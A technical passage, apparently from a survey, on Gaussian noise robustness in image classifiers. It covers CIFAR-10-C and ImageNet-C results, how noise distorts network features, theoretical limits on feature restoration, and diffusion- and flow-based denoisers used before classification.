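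Laugros and colleagues computed the scores for ImageNet-C on a subset of 100 classes, using two network designs that gave very similar results. The noises overlapped strongly with one another. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped substantially. Eight of the 15 corruptions (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) contributed most of the overlap, and methods designed for robustness improved much more on these eight than on the other seven. One method that trains on learned noise reduced the average corruption error by 21 points on the eight and by 5 points on the rest.

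They also found two kinds of damage that did not overlap with anything in the benchmark: a uniform border around the picture and a uniform square covering part of it. The same noise-trained network scored better on the benchmark than an ordinary network, but its corruption error on the covering square, a common form of damage, was 71%, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

The overlap scores come from ImageNet-C, but CIFAR-10-C has the same 15 main corruptions, and the large effect of Gaussian noise training on shot noise is consistent with those scores. Three of the 15 corruptions are noise, so a method that gains 30 points on each of them and nothing elsewhere raises the overall average by six points. Readers could easily mistake this for a modest improvement on all corruptions. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) also reports a "structural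 mCE" that leaves out the noise group. Work on Gaussian noise would benefit from reporting results without the noise group too.

### From synthetic damage to natural change

Images also vary with camera, place and drawing style, and researchers call such differences natural distribution shifts. Evidence is divided on whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to these shifts. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found little transfer, while Hendrycks and colleagues found that some augmentation methods did help on real-world changes. Mintun and colleagues note this conflict and suggest that both groups could be right, because they compared different sets of corruptions and gains may transfer only where the synthetic and natural versions look alike. Mintun and colleagues did not test this explanation on natural images.

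Better networks can improve on both kinds of test. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a successor to DINOv2 that gained 10 percentage points on artistic renderings of ImageNet objects, 6 on sketches and 13 on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. It also had the best ImageNet-C result in that comparison. These results do not show that corruption robustness caused the other gains, since a generally stronger network should do better on all of these tests. There is even less reason to expect a repair that targets only Gaussian noise to help with sketches or unfamiliar objects. The plausible natural counterpart of Gaussian noise is camera noise, which the benchmark's noise only approximates.

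### The best current results

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard scores 94.78% on clean images and 73.46% on corrupted ones. Two entries share first place at 92.78%. One is an ensemble of networks from which the designers removed 95% of the connections, and the other, NoisyMix, combines augmentation with noise injected during training. NoisyMix scores 96.73% on clean images, only about four percentage points higher than on corrupted ones. A network trained on Gaussian noise scores 85.04% on corrupted images, and its entry carries a note that CIFAR-10-C includes this corruption.

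The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2022. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) have since achieved a better result, 93.54%, in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They added images from a generative model to the training set and restyled some training images to resemble artworks, which changes textures but leaves shapes largely intact. The gain over 92.78% is small, but it removes about a tenth of the remaining errors.

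Large pretrained models do better on clean images than on CIFAR-10-C. Odonnat and colleagues found that a linear classifier on DINOv2 features reached 99.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. The large version of CLIP tested in *Position Aware Layer Queries* had a clean error of 4.63% but an average error of 24.5% at severity level 5. Training at test time lowered that average to 13.0%.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | What the average covers |
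|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 73.46% | 15 corruptions, five levels |
| NoisyMix (RobustBench) | 96.73% | 92.78% | 15 corruptions, five levels |
| Pretrained vision transformer (Mehrbod and colleagues) | 98.6% | 74.0% | 19 corruptions, level 5 |
| Large CLIP model (*Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models*) | 95.4% | 75.5% | level 5 |
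| The same model with test-time training | 97.1% | 87.0% | level 5 |

The lower three rows cover only the hardest level, so they do not show that pretrained models are no better than the ordinary network in the first row. If the vision transformer's accuracy falls steadily from level to level, its accuracies at levels 1, 3 and 5 give a rough estimate of 83% to 87% for its five-level average. That is well above the ordinary network but apparently below NoisyMix, a much smaller model with lower clean accuracy. The comparison is inexact because the transformer's average includes extra corruptions, but these would have to be unusually hard to explain the gap. On CIFAR-10-C, training on varied and noisy images has so far helped more than pretraining on a large collection of clean ones.

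## How Gaussian noise changes features, and how much can be recovered

Benchmark scores measure how often noise changes a model's decisions. These changes result from distorted features. The distortion starts in the first convolutional layer, where it is easy to calculate, and takes a different form after the first nonlinear step.

### Noise in the first filters

A filter computes a weighted sum of pixels, so its output for a noisy picture is its output for the clean picture plus the same weighted sum of the noise. If the filter's weights are w, noise with standard deviation σ adds a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the filter's average output stays the same, apart from the effect of clipping.

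Some filters suffer much more than others. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so most of the picture's variation is spread over broad areas. Noise varies as much between neighbours as between distant pixels. Suppose that the values in one colour channel have a standard deviation of 0.25 and that adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.95. At severity level 5, where σ = 0.10, two simple filters give these results:

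| Filter | Standard deviation due to the picture | Standard deviation due to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a 3×3 patch | about 0.24 | 0.033 |
| Difference between two adjacent pixels | 0.079 | 0.141 |

The difference filter's output is now mostly noise, while the averaging filter's output is still mostly image signal. Networks need difference filters in their early layers to detect edges and fine texture, so high-frequency noise can seriously corrupt the first layer's output even when the picture looks only slightly grainy.

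### How zero-mean noise becomes a shift

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets negative values to zero, so noise with mean zero in its input changes its mean output. If a unit's clean input is 0 and the noise has standard deviation s, the noisy input is negative in half of the draws and the output is 0. In the other half, the output averages about 0.8s. The mean output is therefore about 0.4s, although the clean output is 0.

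For a clean input u, the mean output is

mean = u Φ(u/s) + s φ(u/s)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) gives this formula together with one for the variance, and credits Frey and Hinton with introducing both to neural networks in 1999. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) reaches the same mean by a different route, as the limit of the formula for a smooth relative of the ReLU. The two formulas give the following values:

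| Clean input | Clean output | Mean noisy output | Shift in the mean | Standard deviation of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2s | 0 | 0.01s | 0.01s | 0.08s |
| −s | 0 | 0.08s | 0.08s | 0.26s |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40s | 0.40s | 0.58s |
| s | s | 1.08s | 0.08s | 0.87s |
| 2s | 2s | 2.01s | 0.01s | 0.98s |

The shift is always upward, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It is large only for inputs near zero. Batch normalisation puts many inputs there because it centres each channel before the ReLU. If a channel's clean inputs follow a standard normal distribution and noise adds a variance of 0.25, the channel's average output rises from 0.40 to 0.45.

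### Shared shift and scatter

For image i, let δ_i = g(x̃_i) − g(x_i) be the displacement of its feature, and let δ̄ be the average displacement over N images. The total squared displacement then splits exactly into two parts:

Σ_i ‖δ_i‖² = N‖δ̄‖² + Σ_i ‖δ_i − δ̄‖²

The first part is the shift that all images share. It changes the margin between "frog" and "cat" by the same amount for every image, which favours one of the two classes throughout the test set. Subtracting one constant vector removes this shift. The second part is scatter, which subtracting a constant cannot remove. Some of the scatter comes from the random draw of the noise, and the rest comes from the image itself, because the ReLU's shift depends on the clean input.

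The ratio of shift to scatter depends on where in the network it is measured. Suppose all 64 positions in a final map had a clean input of 0 and independent noise. Each would have a shift of 0.40s and a scatter of 0.58s. After global average pooling, their mean would still have a shift of 0.40s, but its scatter would be only 0.07s. In a real network, nearby positions depend on overlapping patches of the same noise, so pooling reduces the scatter less.

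### Means, variances and correlations

Noise also changes how features vary together. If the rows of a matrix W hold the first layer's filters and Σ is the covariance matrix of their outputs on clean patches, then before clipping and the ReLU the covariance under noise is

Σ_noisy = Σ + σ² W Wᵀ

Gaussian noise with variance σ² raises the variance of a channel with filter w by σ²‖w‖². It changes the covariance of two channels by σ² times the inner product of their filters, so channels with similar filters receive similar noise. The noise can therefore raise or lower the correlation between channels. If two channels have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, adding independent noise of variance 0.5 to each lowers their correlation to 0.6. Two uncorrelated channels with similar filters become positively correlated.

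*Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives exact results for a small network with normally distributed input. It treats the ReLU as the main obstacle to the calculation, since a convolution only transforms the mean and covariance linearly. After one ReLU the features are no longer normal, so applying the same formulas layer after layer gives an approximation.

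Schneider and colleagues measured how corruption changes features in deep networks by comparing feature statistics on clean ImageNet and ImageNet-C. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another. In a 50-layer network, this distance was largest in early and late layers that reduce the resolution of the feature maps. Averaged over layers, it closely tracked the error rate within each group of corruptions, including noise. The remaining mismatch still predicted errors after they replaced the stored BN statistics with newly computed ones, so correcting each channel's mean and variance did not repair all the damage.

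You, Lu and Huang (2025), in *Test-time Correlation Alignment*, measured the change by severity on CIFAR-10-C itself. They took the final features of an 18-layer network and computed

distance = ‖Σ_clean − Σ_corrupted‖² / (4d²)

where d is the number of features and the squared norm adds up the squared differences between all matrix entries. The distance increased as severity rose from level 1 to level 5, on a plot with a scale from 60 to 160. They call it a correlation distance, but it compares covariances, so part of the increase may reflect larger or smaller variances with the correlations unchanged. It also describes CIFAR-10-C corruptions in general and does not isolate Gaussian noise.

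The damage varied across images. When You and colleagues sorted the corrupted images into ten groups by the network's confidence, the groups with the highest confidence had covariances closest to those of clean images. Their correction methods use this pattern to estimate clean statistics without clean images.

### The best estimate of a clean feature

A repair that depends on the individual image can remove more than the shared shift, but it still has a limit. Let h be the clean feature, z the noisy one, and r(z) any restoration. Write m(z) = E[h | z] for the average of all clean features that could have produced z, weighted by their probability. Then

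E‖h − r(z)‖² = E‖h − m(z)‖² + E‖m(z) − r(z)‖²

The cross term vanishes because h − m(z) averages to zero for every value of z. The first term on the right does not depend on r, and the second is zero only when r(z) = m(z). The conditional mean m(z) therefore minimizes the squared error, and the first term is the error that no restoration can remove.

A single feature with normal signal and normal noise shows the size of this limit. Let h have mean 0 and variance 1, and let z = h + e, where e is independent noise with variance 0.25. The conditional mean is then proportional to z. An estimate az has the error

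(1 − a)² + 0.25a²

which is smallest at a = 1/1.25 = 0.8. The best restoration shrinks the observation to 0.8 of its value and leaves an error variance of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. Without any restoration, the error variance is 0.25. Perfect knowledge of the noise level and of the distribution of clean features removes only a fifth of the squared error.

Restoration helps a frozen classifier when features differ in their ratio of signal to noise, because the best factor for each feature is its signal variance divided by the sum of its signal and noise variances. A feature with signal variance 0.05 and the same noise as before keeps only 17% of its value, so its noise contributes much less to the class scores. Multiplying every feature by 0.8 would change few decisions, and none if the class scores had no added constants.

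The restored features also vary less than clean features, with a variance of 0.8 in the example instead of 1. Corrections that match means and covariances scale z by 0.894 instead, which restores the variance to 1 but raises the error slightly, from 0.200 to 0.211. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that a restoration can always reproduce the clean distribution with at most twice the minimum squared error, which would be 0.400 in this example.

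### When the average belongs to another class

Clean features of different classes often form separate clusters, and averaging across clusters can do harm. Blau and Michaeli give the example of a quantity that can only be −1, 0 or 1. After noise of standard deviation 1 is added, the quantity's conditional mean given the noisy value can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, including at values the clean quantity never takes. They also note that an average of valid images need not be a valid image, and show that denoising handwritten digits with the conditional mean produces blurred shapes.

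The same toy problem can represent three classes. Put cats at −1, frogs at 0 and dogs at 1, with probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45%. A noisy value of 0 is then a cat with probability 42%, a dog with probability 42% and a frog with probability 15%. The conditional mean is 0, exactly the clean feature of a frog, which is the least likely of the three. A frozen classifier that picks the nearest clean value gives these results over all noisy values:

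| Input to the frozen classifier | Mean squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy value, unrestored | 1.00 | 66% |
| Conditional mean | 0.44 | 62% |
| Most probable clean value | 0.67 | 76% |

The restoration with the lowest squared error removes more than half of that error but makes the classifier less accurate. Choosing the most probable clean value leaves a larger squared error but gives the highest accuracy. However, the classifier then misclassifies every frog image.

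Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, proved a general version of this conflict. Allowing the restored signal to differ more from the original never raises the lowest error rate achievable with a fixed classifier, and may lower it. They recommend including the classification error in the training objective of any restoration meant for a fixed classifier. In practice the conflict is mild when the noise is weak, because nearly all the clean features compatible with z belong to one class and their average stays inside that class's cluster.

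### No restoration adds information about the label

In the toy problem, 76% is also the highest accuracy that any method can reach. Applying a restoration r and then a classifier c to the noisy feature z gives c(r(z)), which is itself a classifier of noisy features, so it can't be more accurate than the best one.

Information theory has a matching result, the data processing inequality. For a label y,

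I(y; r(z)) ≤ I(y; z)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Liu and colleagues proved the corresponding inequality for the error rates of optimal two-class classifiers. They also identified when processing costs nothing: two inputs that call for different decisions must never lead to the same output.

The inequality applies at every step from the clean image to the noisy image, then to the noisy feature and the restored feature. The noisy image contains at least as much information about the label as any feature computed from it. Restoring features at the last layer cannot recover information that earlier layers discarded, whereas an image denoiser operates before those layers discard it. Training a restoration method on clean images captures what frogs usually look like, which helps it use the information in z, but adds no information about the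 particular image.

Restoration can still help, because a network trained on clean images is usually far from the best classifier of noisy features. The rise from 66% to 76% shows that restoration can bring it closer. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) treats this benefit as obvious and examines a harder case, in which the classifier trains on data with the same noise as the test data. The paper's model has two normally distributed classes in d dimensions, and the classifier estimates each class mean from a finite number of examples. Turgeman and Tirer proved that, when both classes have the same number of examples, a projection that discards directions without class information always reduces a close approximation of the error.

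The gain can be small. With 2,000 dimensions, 5,000 examples per class and class means 1.5 noise standard deviations from their midpoint, their formula gives an error of 7.5%, and a projection to 1,000 dimensions lowers it to 7.1%. The processing makes the label easier to learn from limited examples, but this advantage disappears as the number of examples grows. With unlimited data, the error would be 6.7% with or without the projection.

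### Replacing noisy activations with clean ones

An experimenter who has the clean picture can get around the information limit and measure what a perfect repair would achieve. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* by copying activations, the features at some point inside a network, from a run on the clean picture into a run on its corrupted copy. They tested three language models that accept pictures, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on the 765 multiple-choice questions about photographs in RealWorldQA. They applied the 15 main corruptions at severity level 5. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 50.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and by 8 to 11 points in the other two models.

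In these models, a vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, called visual tokens, each describing a small region. The language model then uses the whole sequence instead of the single pooled vector that a CIFAR-10 classifier uses.

In the first experiment, Piórczyński and colleagues moved every token part of the way toward its clean value:

activation used = (1 − α) × noisy activation + α × clean activation

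The test used 200 questions with Qwen2.5-VL-3B under Gaussian noise, at three depths in the encoder and at the connection to the language model. At all four places, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to α and reached the clean level at α = 1. The full recovery at α = 1 follows from the design, because a full replacement removes all trace of the noisy image from later layers. The steady rise at lower values is more informative, because it means that moving the features part of the way in the right direction recovers some of the lost accuracy.

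They then replaced only some of the activations in the encoder's last block. To recover half of the lost accuracy, they had to replace about a third of the image patches or 60% of the feature dimensions. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, replacing fewer than about 20% of the dimensions recovered almost none of it. Choosing patches or dimensions by the size or variability of their clean activations did not reveal a small group responsible for most of the damage. They also tried replacing the output of a single component of the encoder, which recovered no more than about half of the models' lost preference for the correct answer, with one ambiguous exception.

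The makeup of the displacements explains why simpler corrections failed. Piórczyński and colleagues divided the total squared displacement of the tokens into a part shared by all tokens, a part specific to each position, a part specific to each image, and a remainder. The remainder was by far the largest. The shared part was at most 30% of the total, even in an early block where noise made it unusually large. When they averaged each image's tokens first, the shared part accounted for most of the squared displacement at almost every layer, which is consistent with the pooling calculation above.

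The effect on accuracy followed the same split. A linear classifier trained on pooled clean features to recognise five types of scene lost accuracy under Gaussian noise, and matching the mean and standard deviation of each feature recovered 75% to 89% of that loss. A similar correction to individual tokens changed the language models' accuracy on RealWorldQA by less than one percentage point. The scene labels came from clustering the clean features, which makes the classifier's task easier than it would be with independent labels. Still, a CIFAR-10 network with global average pooling is more like the classifier than like the language models, so the poor result for tokens is weak evidence against feature restoration on CIFAR-10-C.

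### Do restored features leave the familiar region?

In *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters*, Li, Xiao and colleagues warn that moving features closer to clean ones can make a model worse. They trained several kinds of repair on 75,000 pairs of clean and degraded images to minimize only the squared distance between features. The distance fell, but so did performance on the models' tasks. They attribute the drop to the repaired features leaving the region occupied by clean features, the only region where the rest of the model works reliably. In support, they found that the repaired features were closer to their clean partners, but their distribution as a whole had moved further from that of the clean features.

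Piórczyński and colleagues tested this idea with their interpolation. Accuracy did not dip or stall along the straight line from a noisy activation to its clean partner, which is evidence that the line stayed within the familiar region. They suggest the harm arises when a method pulls a feature toward something other than its own clean partner, such as a population average. They acknowledge that they inferred this from accuracy, in one model and under one corruption, and did not directly measure whether the features stayed in the region.

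That suggestion does not fully fit Li and colleagues' experiment, which used each image's own clean partner as the target. A better explanation is that a repair trained on squared distance learns to output the conditional mean, which is the average of the possible clean features. That average can lie outside the familiar region even though every training target was inside it. Interpolation instead uses the true clean activation, which a trained repair does not have for a new image.

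Piórczyński and colleagues' attempts to train a repair support this reading. They fitted a linear map from noisy tokens to their clean counterparts, but it lowered accuracy at most layers. They attribute this to the map shrinking detail it could not predict. A small neural network did better but recovered at most a quarter of the lost accuracy. Both maps worked on one token at a time, so a repair that also used the surrounding tokens might recover more.

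As a remedy, Li and colleagues add a second network that learns to distinguish repaired features from clean ones, and they train the repair to make that distinction harder. This pushes the repaired features toward the overall distribution of clean features as well as toward their individual clean counterparts. With this addition, the score on a benchmark of degraded images rose from 58.79 to 59.39. Training on squared distance alone had left the score below that of the unrepaired model.

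## Removing noise from the image before classification

A denoiser D estimates the clean image from the noisy image x̃, and a frozen classifier f then predicts f(D(x̃)). The same denoiser can be used with many classifiers, but it also processes images that have no noise and can damage them.

### Non-local means on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich tried this pipeline with non-local means, a denoising method from 2005 that needs no training. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels from the same picture:

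x̂_i = Σ_j w_ij x̃_j, with w_ij proportional to exp(−‖P_i − P_j‖² / h²)

Here P_i is the small patch around pixel i, and the weights for each pixel add up to 1. A patch of sky resembles many other patches of sky, so averaging their centres cancels much of the noise. The constant h sets how much two patches may differ and still influence each other. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted the denoising strength to the estimated noise in each picture, which should have left clean pictures almost unchanged.

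Denoising raised the mean corruption error (mCE) of a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) from 76.7% to 82.1%. A suggested explanation is that the method removed subtle detail even from images without noise, and that this slight blurring under the other corruptions outweighed the gains on noise. A rise of 5.4 points in the average over 15 corruptions is a total of 81 points. If denoising had no effect on the three noise corruptions, the other twelve got worse by almost 7 points each on average. If it helped on noise, the losses elsewhere were even larger.

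The noise estimate, which came from a 1993 method by Donoho and Johnstone, may have contributed. The method infers the noise level from the finest detail in a picture. Fur, grass and gravel also have fine detail, so a sharp, clean photograph of them can get an estimate well above zero.

Hendrycks and Dietterich had more success with a filter that evens out local contrast, which lowered the mCE to 74.5%. In that experiment they also fine-tuned the whole network for five epochs on filtered images, so it could adapt to the filter's side effects in a way that a frozen classifier cannot.

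### Tweedie's formula

A learned denoiser trains on clean pictures x and noisy copies x̃, and it usually minimizes the squared pixel error ‖D(x̃) − x‖². As with features, the conditional mean, here E[x | x̃], gives the lowest squared error. Tweedie's formula connects this mean to the probability density of noisy pictures,

p(x̃) = ∫ p_clean(x) N(x̃; x, σ²I) dx

where N is the normal density of the noisy picture around the clean one. Taking the gradient with respect to x̃ multiplies the expression inside the integral by (x − x̃)/σ². Dividing by p(x̃) then turns the integral into an average over all the clean pictures that could have produced x̃:

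∇ log p(x̃) = (E[x | x̃] − x̃) / σ²

Rearranging gives the formula itself:

E[x | x̃] = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p(x̃)

The score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, and it points toward more probable ones. Subtracting a good denoiser's input from its output and dividing by the noise variance σ² gives the score, without an explicit formula for the density. A denoiser trained only to remove noise therefore also learns about the distribution of images.

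If pixel values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.25 and the denoiser processes each pixel separately, the formula moves each noisy value 14% of the way toward the average at σ = 0.10. A real denoiser can do much better because it can use neighbouring pixels to estimate whether a value belongs to an edge or a smooth surface.

The density p describes noisy images at one σ, so the correct step depends on the noise level. The formula also assumes that the images were not clipped, which is nearly true for most CIFAR-10-C images.

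### Restoring a picture with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a denoiser for a whole range of noise levels. During training, it receives clean pictures mixed with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

As the step number t rises to its maximum, often 1,000, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 and the picture becomes almost pure noise. A network ε_θ(x_t, t) learns to predict the noise in the noisy picture x_t. Restoring a picture for a classifier then takes four steps.

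1. **Choose the noise level.** Dividing x_t by √ᾱ_t gives the clean picture plus noise with standard deviation √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t). *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes choosing the t at which this value best matches σ. Diffusion models usually scale pixels from −1 to 1, which doubles σ. On a common schedule of 1,000 steps, severity level 1 of CIFAR-10-C then corresponds to about step 21 and level 5 to about step 58.
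2. **Prepare the picture.** If it already has Gaussian noise of a known level, multiplying it by √ᾱ_t is enough. For other damage, some methods add fresh noise to drown the damage out, and then remove both.
3. **Denoise.** A single step subtracts all the predicted noise: x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t. This is Tweedie's formula in different notation. The alternative is to remove a little noise at a time, with a new prediction at each step.
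4. **Classify the result.** The frozen classifier receives the restored picture at its usual pixel scale.

A single denoising step returns an estimate of the conditional mean, which is blurred wherever the noisy image leaves the content uncertain. Many small steps usually give a sharper image, but the added detail may be wrong. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez et al., 2025) reports that DiffPure, a many-step method, tends to change the structure or meaning of images. DiffPure is designed to remove adversarial perturbations, and it always adds noise before denoising.

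*Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the difficulty of adding enough noise to remove the corruption without erasing information about the class. Its method, diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), adds noise and then guides its removal. At each step of the removal, DDA estimates the final image, compares low-resolution versions of that estimate and the original input, and adjusts the image to reduce the difference. The classifier then processes both the input and the restored image, and DDA averages the two sets of class probabilities, so a confident prediction from the original can still prevail if the restoration has garbled the image.

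Adding noise to an already noisy picture leaves it with more noise than the model's starting step is designed for. Variances add, so a picture with σ = 0.10 that receives equally strong fresh noise has a total σ of about 0.14, even though the model starts at the step for 0.10. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) found that adding noise first lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The paper's explanation is that corruptions, unlike adversarial perturbations, have no size limit, so the added noise does not mask them.

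FlowPure replaces the diffusion model with a flow, a network that learns the direction and speed at which a noisy picture should move toward its clean original. Collaert and colleagues trained the Gaussian variant on straight paths from pictures with σ = 0.3 to clean ones. A picture with less noise lies partway along this path, so restoration starts at time 1 − σ/0.3, which is two thirds of the way for σ = 0.1, and covers the rest in ten steps. Straight paths allow larger steps with less error, but this method also needs to know σ.

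### Pixel loss and feature loss

Squared pixel error penalizes all errors of the same size equally, although errors toward the classifier's decision boundary do the most harm to classification. Training a denoiser on pixel error alone therefore does not specifically discourage those errors.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) reports that squared pixel error was not the best objective for recognition. The alternative, the stability objective, penalizes the denoiser when the frozen classifier's prediction for the denoised image differs from a label that the classifier itself supplied. Training needs no human labels, but it needs gradients through the classifier. When the classifier's weights are unavailable, other classifiers can stand in for it. The denoiser can also be trained on squared pixel error first, then fine-tuned with the stability objective.

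Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, compare features instead of predictions. Their denoiser minimizes

1 − cos( g(D(x̃)), g(x) ) + λ ‖D(x̃) − x‖

averaged over pictures and noise. Here g is a frozen image encoder. The first term falls as the cosine similarity between the features of the denoised and clean pictures rises. The second is the pixel error, which keeps the output close to a real picture, and λ sets its weight. The gradient passes through the encoder to reach the denoiser, but only the denoiser's weights change.

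Xia and colleagues tested their system on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that accepts images, using 500 images from ten ImageNet classes. Gaussian noise lowered the model's accuracy from 92.4% to 80.4%. The system raised it to 89.8%, recovering 78% of the loss, and left clean accuracy at 92.4%. The gain is not due to the denoiser alone, because the system also refines the features inside the model and averages them over eight noisy copies of each image.

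They did test the denoiser separately on another measure, the certified radius, which is the distance within which the method guarantees that no change to the picture can alter the prediction. For the image encoder CLIP, the denoiser alone raised the average radius from 0.34 to 0.73, the feature refinement alone raised it to 0.62, and the two together raised it to 0.82. The denoiser made the larger contribution, but this result combines the effects of its pixel and feature losses. The gains also depended on the task. When LLaVA captioned 100 pictures with Gaussian noise, the full system raised accuracy only from 69% to 72%, a difference of three pictures that could easily be chance. Accuracy on clean pictures was 92%.

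### Accuracy and running time

Collaert and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. Their method adds Gaussian noise to each image before removing it, so their reported accuracy on clean test images also shows how well the method denoises at a known σ. The classifier, a 28-layer wide residual network, scores 95.81% when no noise is added.

| Noise added and then removed (σ) | Average accuracy over ten runs | Pictures classified correctly in all ten runs |
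|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 93.40% | 83.11% |
| 0.15 | 91.59% | 78.47% |
| 0.20 | 89.22% | 72.20% |
| 0.25 | 86.60% | 66.03% |
| 0.30 | 83.80% | 59.52% |

These values of σ appear to refer to pixels scaled from 0 to 1, since DiffPure has similar accuracy at the diffusion steps that match them on that scale. If so, the first row has the same noise level as severity level 5 of CIFAR-10-C, and the noise lowers accuracy by only 2.4 points after denoising. Without a denoiser, the ordinary network that Ford and colleagues tested averaged 59.3% accuracy under shot noise, which is a similar corruption. The FlowPure result is close to a best case, because the denoiser was trained on exactly this corruption and is given its strength. Even so, the predicted class depends on the random draw of the noise for at least a tenth of the images.

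The gains are smaller across the full range of corruptions. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) tested DiffPure and a new diffusion method, ScoreAG, on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy for an ordinarily trained wide residual network rose from 75.6% to 81.9% with DiffPure and to 83.5% with ScoreAG. These are probably averages over all five severity levels, since 75.6% is close to RobustBench's five-level average for an ordinary network. Adversarially trained networks gained little, and DiffPure lowered the accuracy of one from 88.0% to 86.4%.

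DDA's designers tested it on ImageNet-C at severity level 5.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, no repair | ImageNet-C, no repair | DiffPure | DDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 18.7% | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 81.2% | 33.1% | 24.8% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.9% | 45.6% | 32.7% | 49.4% |

Swin-T is a transformer, and ConvNeXt-B is a large convolutional network. DDA helps all three classifiers, but its gain shrinks from 11.0 points for the weakest to 3.8 for the strongest. DiffPure makes all three worse, probably in part because of mismatched noise. Gao and colleagues ran DiffPure from step 150, which on the common schedule means adding noise with σ = 0.26. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C already has σ = 0.38 before clipping, so the total comes to about 0.46, far above the 0.26 that the model is set to remove.

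Decorruptor, a later diffusion method, trains on clean pictures paired with corrupted copies. It restores a picture in as few as four steps and averages the predictions for the restored and original pictures. With four restored versions of each picture, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the same test from 18.7% to 32.8%. Under Gaussian noise alone, accuracy rose from 6.1% to 41.2%.

Running times differ widely. On a single graphics card, FlowPure took 1.20 seconds to restore and classify 64 CIFAR-10 pictures, and DiffPure took 1.33 seconds. At FlowPure's speed, the 750,000 pictures of the main CIFAR-10-C benchmark would take about four hours. ImageNet pictures are much larger, and DDA adds 19.5 seconds for each one, so restoring the 50,000 pictures of one corruption at one severity level would take more than eleven days. Decorruptor adds 0.14 seconds to make its four versions of each picture,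 so the same set would take about two hours.

### When the noise level is wrong

Song, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Two Simple Principles for Diffusion-Based Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that no single setting suits a clean picture, a slightly noisy one and a very noisy one. The model should leave the first alone and spend many steps on the last. A small calculation shows which mistake costs more. Suppose the clean values of some fine texture have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the denoiser shrinks the noisy values toward their average by the best factor for the σ it assumes. The mean squared errors, in thousandths, are:

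| True σ | No denoising | Denoiser assumes σ = 0.04 | Denoiser assumes σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.04 (level 1) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.10 (level 5) | 10.0 | 7.6 | 5.0 |

Denoising still helps when the denoiser is set for too little noise, although less than it could. On slightly noisy pictures, a setting that is too high is worse than no denoising because it erases texture along with the noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich suspected this kind of damage in their experiment. A fixed setting of 0.09 is nearly right for the top three levels of CIFAR-10-C, but it could harm level 1 and clean pictures.

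There are several ways to reduce the risk of restoration going wrong. *Denoised Smoothing* uses a separate denoiser for each noise level, which helps only if the user knows the level. DDA averages the predictions for the restored and original images, which limits the harm from a bad restoration. Song and colleagues add two forms of guidance to the diffusion process. One keeps the restored image close to the input in squared pixel error, and the other keeps the two images similar in features computed by the diffusion model itself. Song and colleagues report an average gain of 2.4 percentage points on ImageNet-C.

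In *Blind Image Restoration via Merging the Manifold Hypothesis, Kernel Method*, Bar, Mor Yosef and colleagues (2026) try to restore pictures without being told the noise level. They assume that clean pictures lie near a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all pictures. A network learns the distance to that surface, and restoration pulls a damaged picture in the direction that reduces it. A second pull, toward a weighted average of similar training examples, favours common pictures over rare ones. The process stops when the estimated probability of the restored picture levels off, so nobody has to set the number of steps. But in the version that works on compressed pictures, they still choose the strength of the two pulls according to how damaged the input is, so the method is not entirely blind to the noise level.

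Tests of the manifold method used handwritten digits and face photographs, and measured image quality instead of classification accuracy. One measure, LPIPS, compares images using a trained network's features, and lower scores are better. On one set of faces with noise of σ = 0.1, the diffusion-based restorer DiffBIR scored 0.024 and the manifold method 0.042. At σ = 0.2, DiffBIR's score rose to 0.354, while the manifold method's rose only to 0.058. An ordinary denoising network also scored 0.058, so the result mainly shows that the manifold method is stable as noise increases, not that it is better than other methods. On another measure, which compares whole collections of restored and clean images, the manifold method did clearly better than that network.

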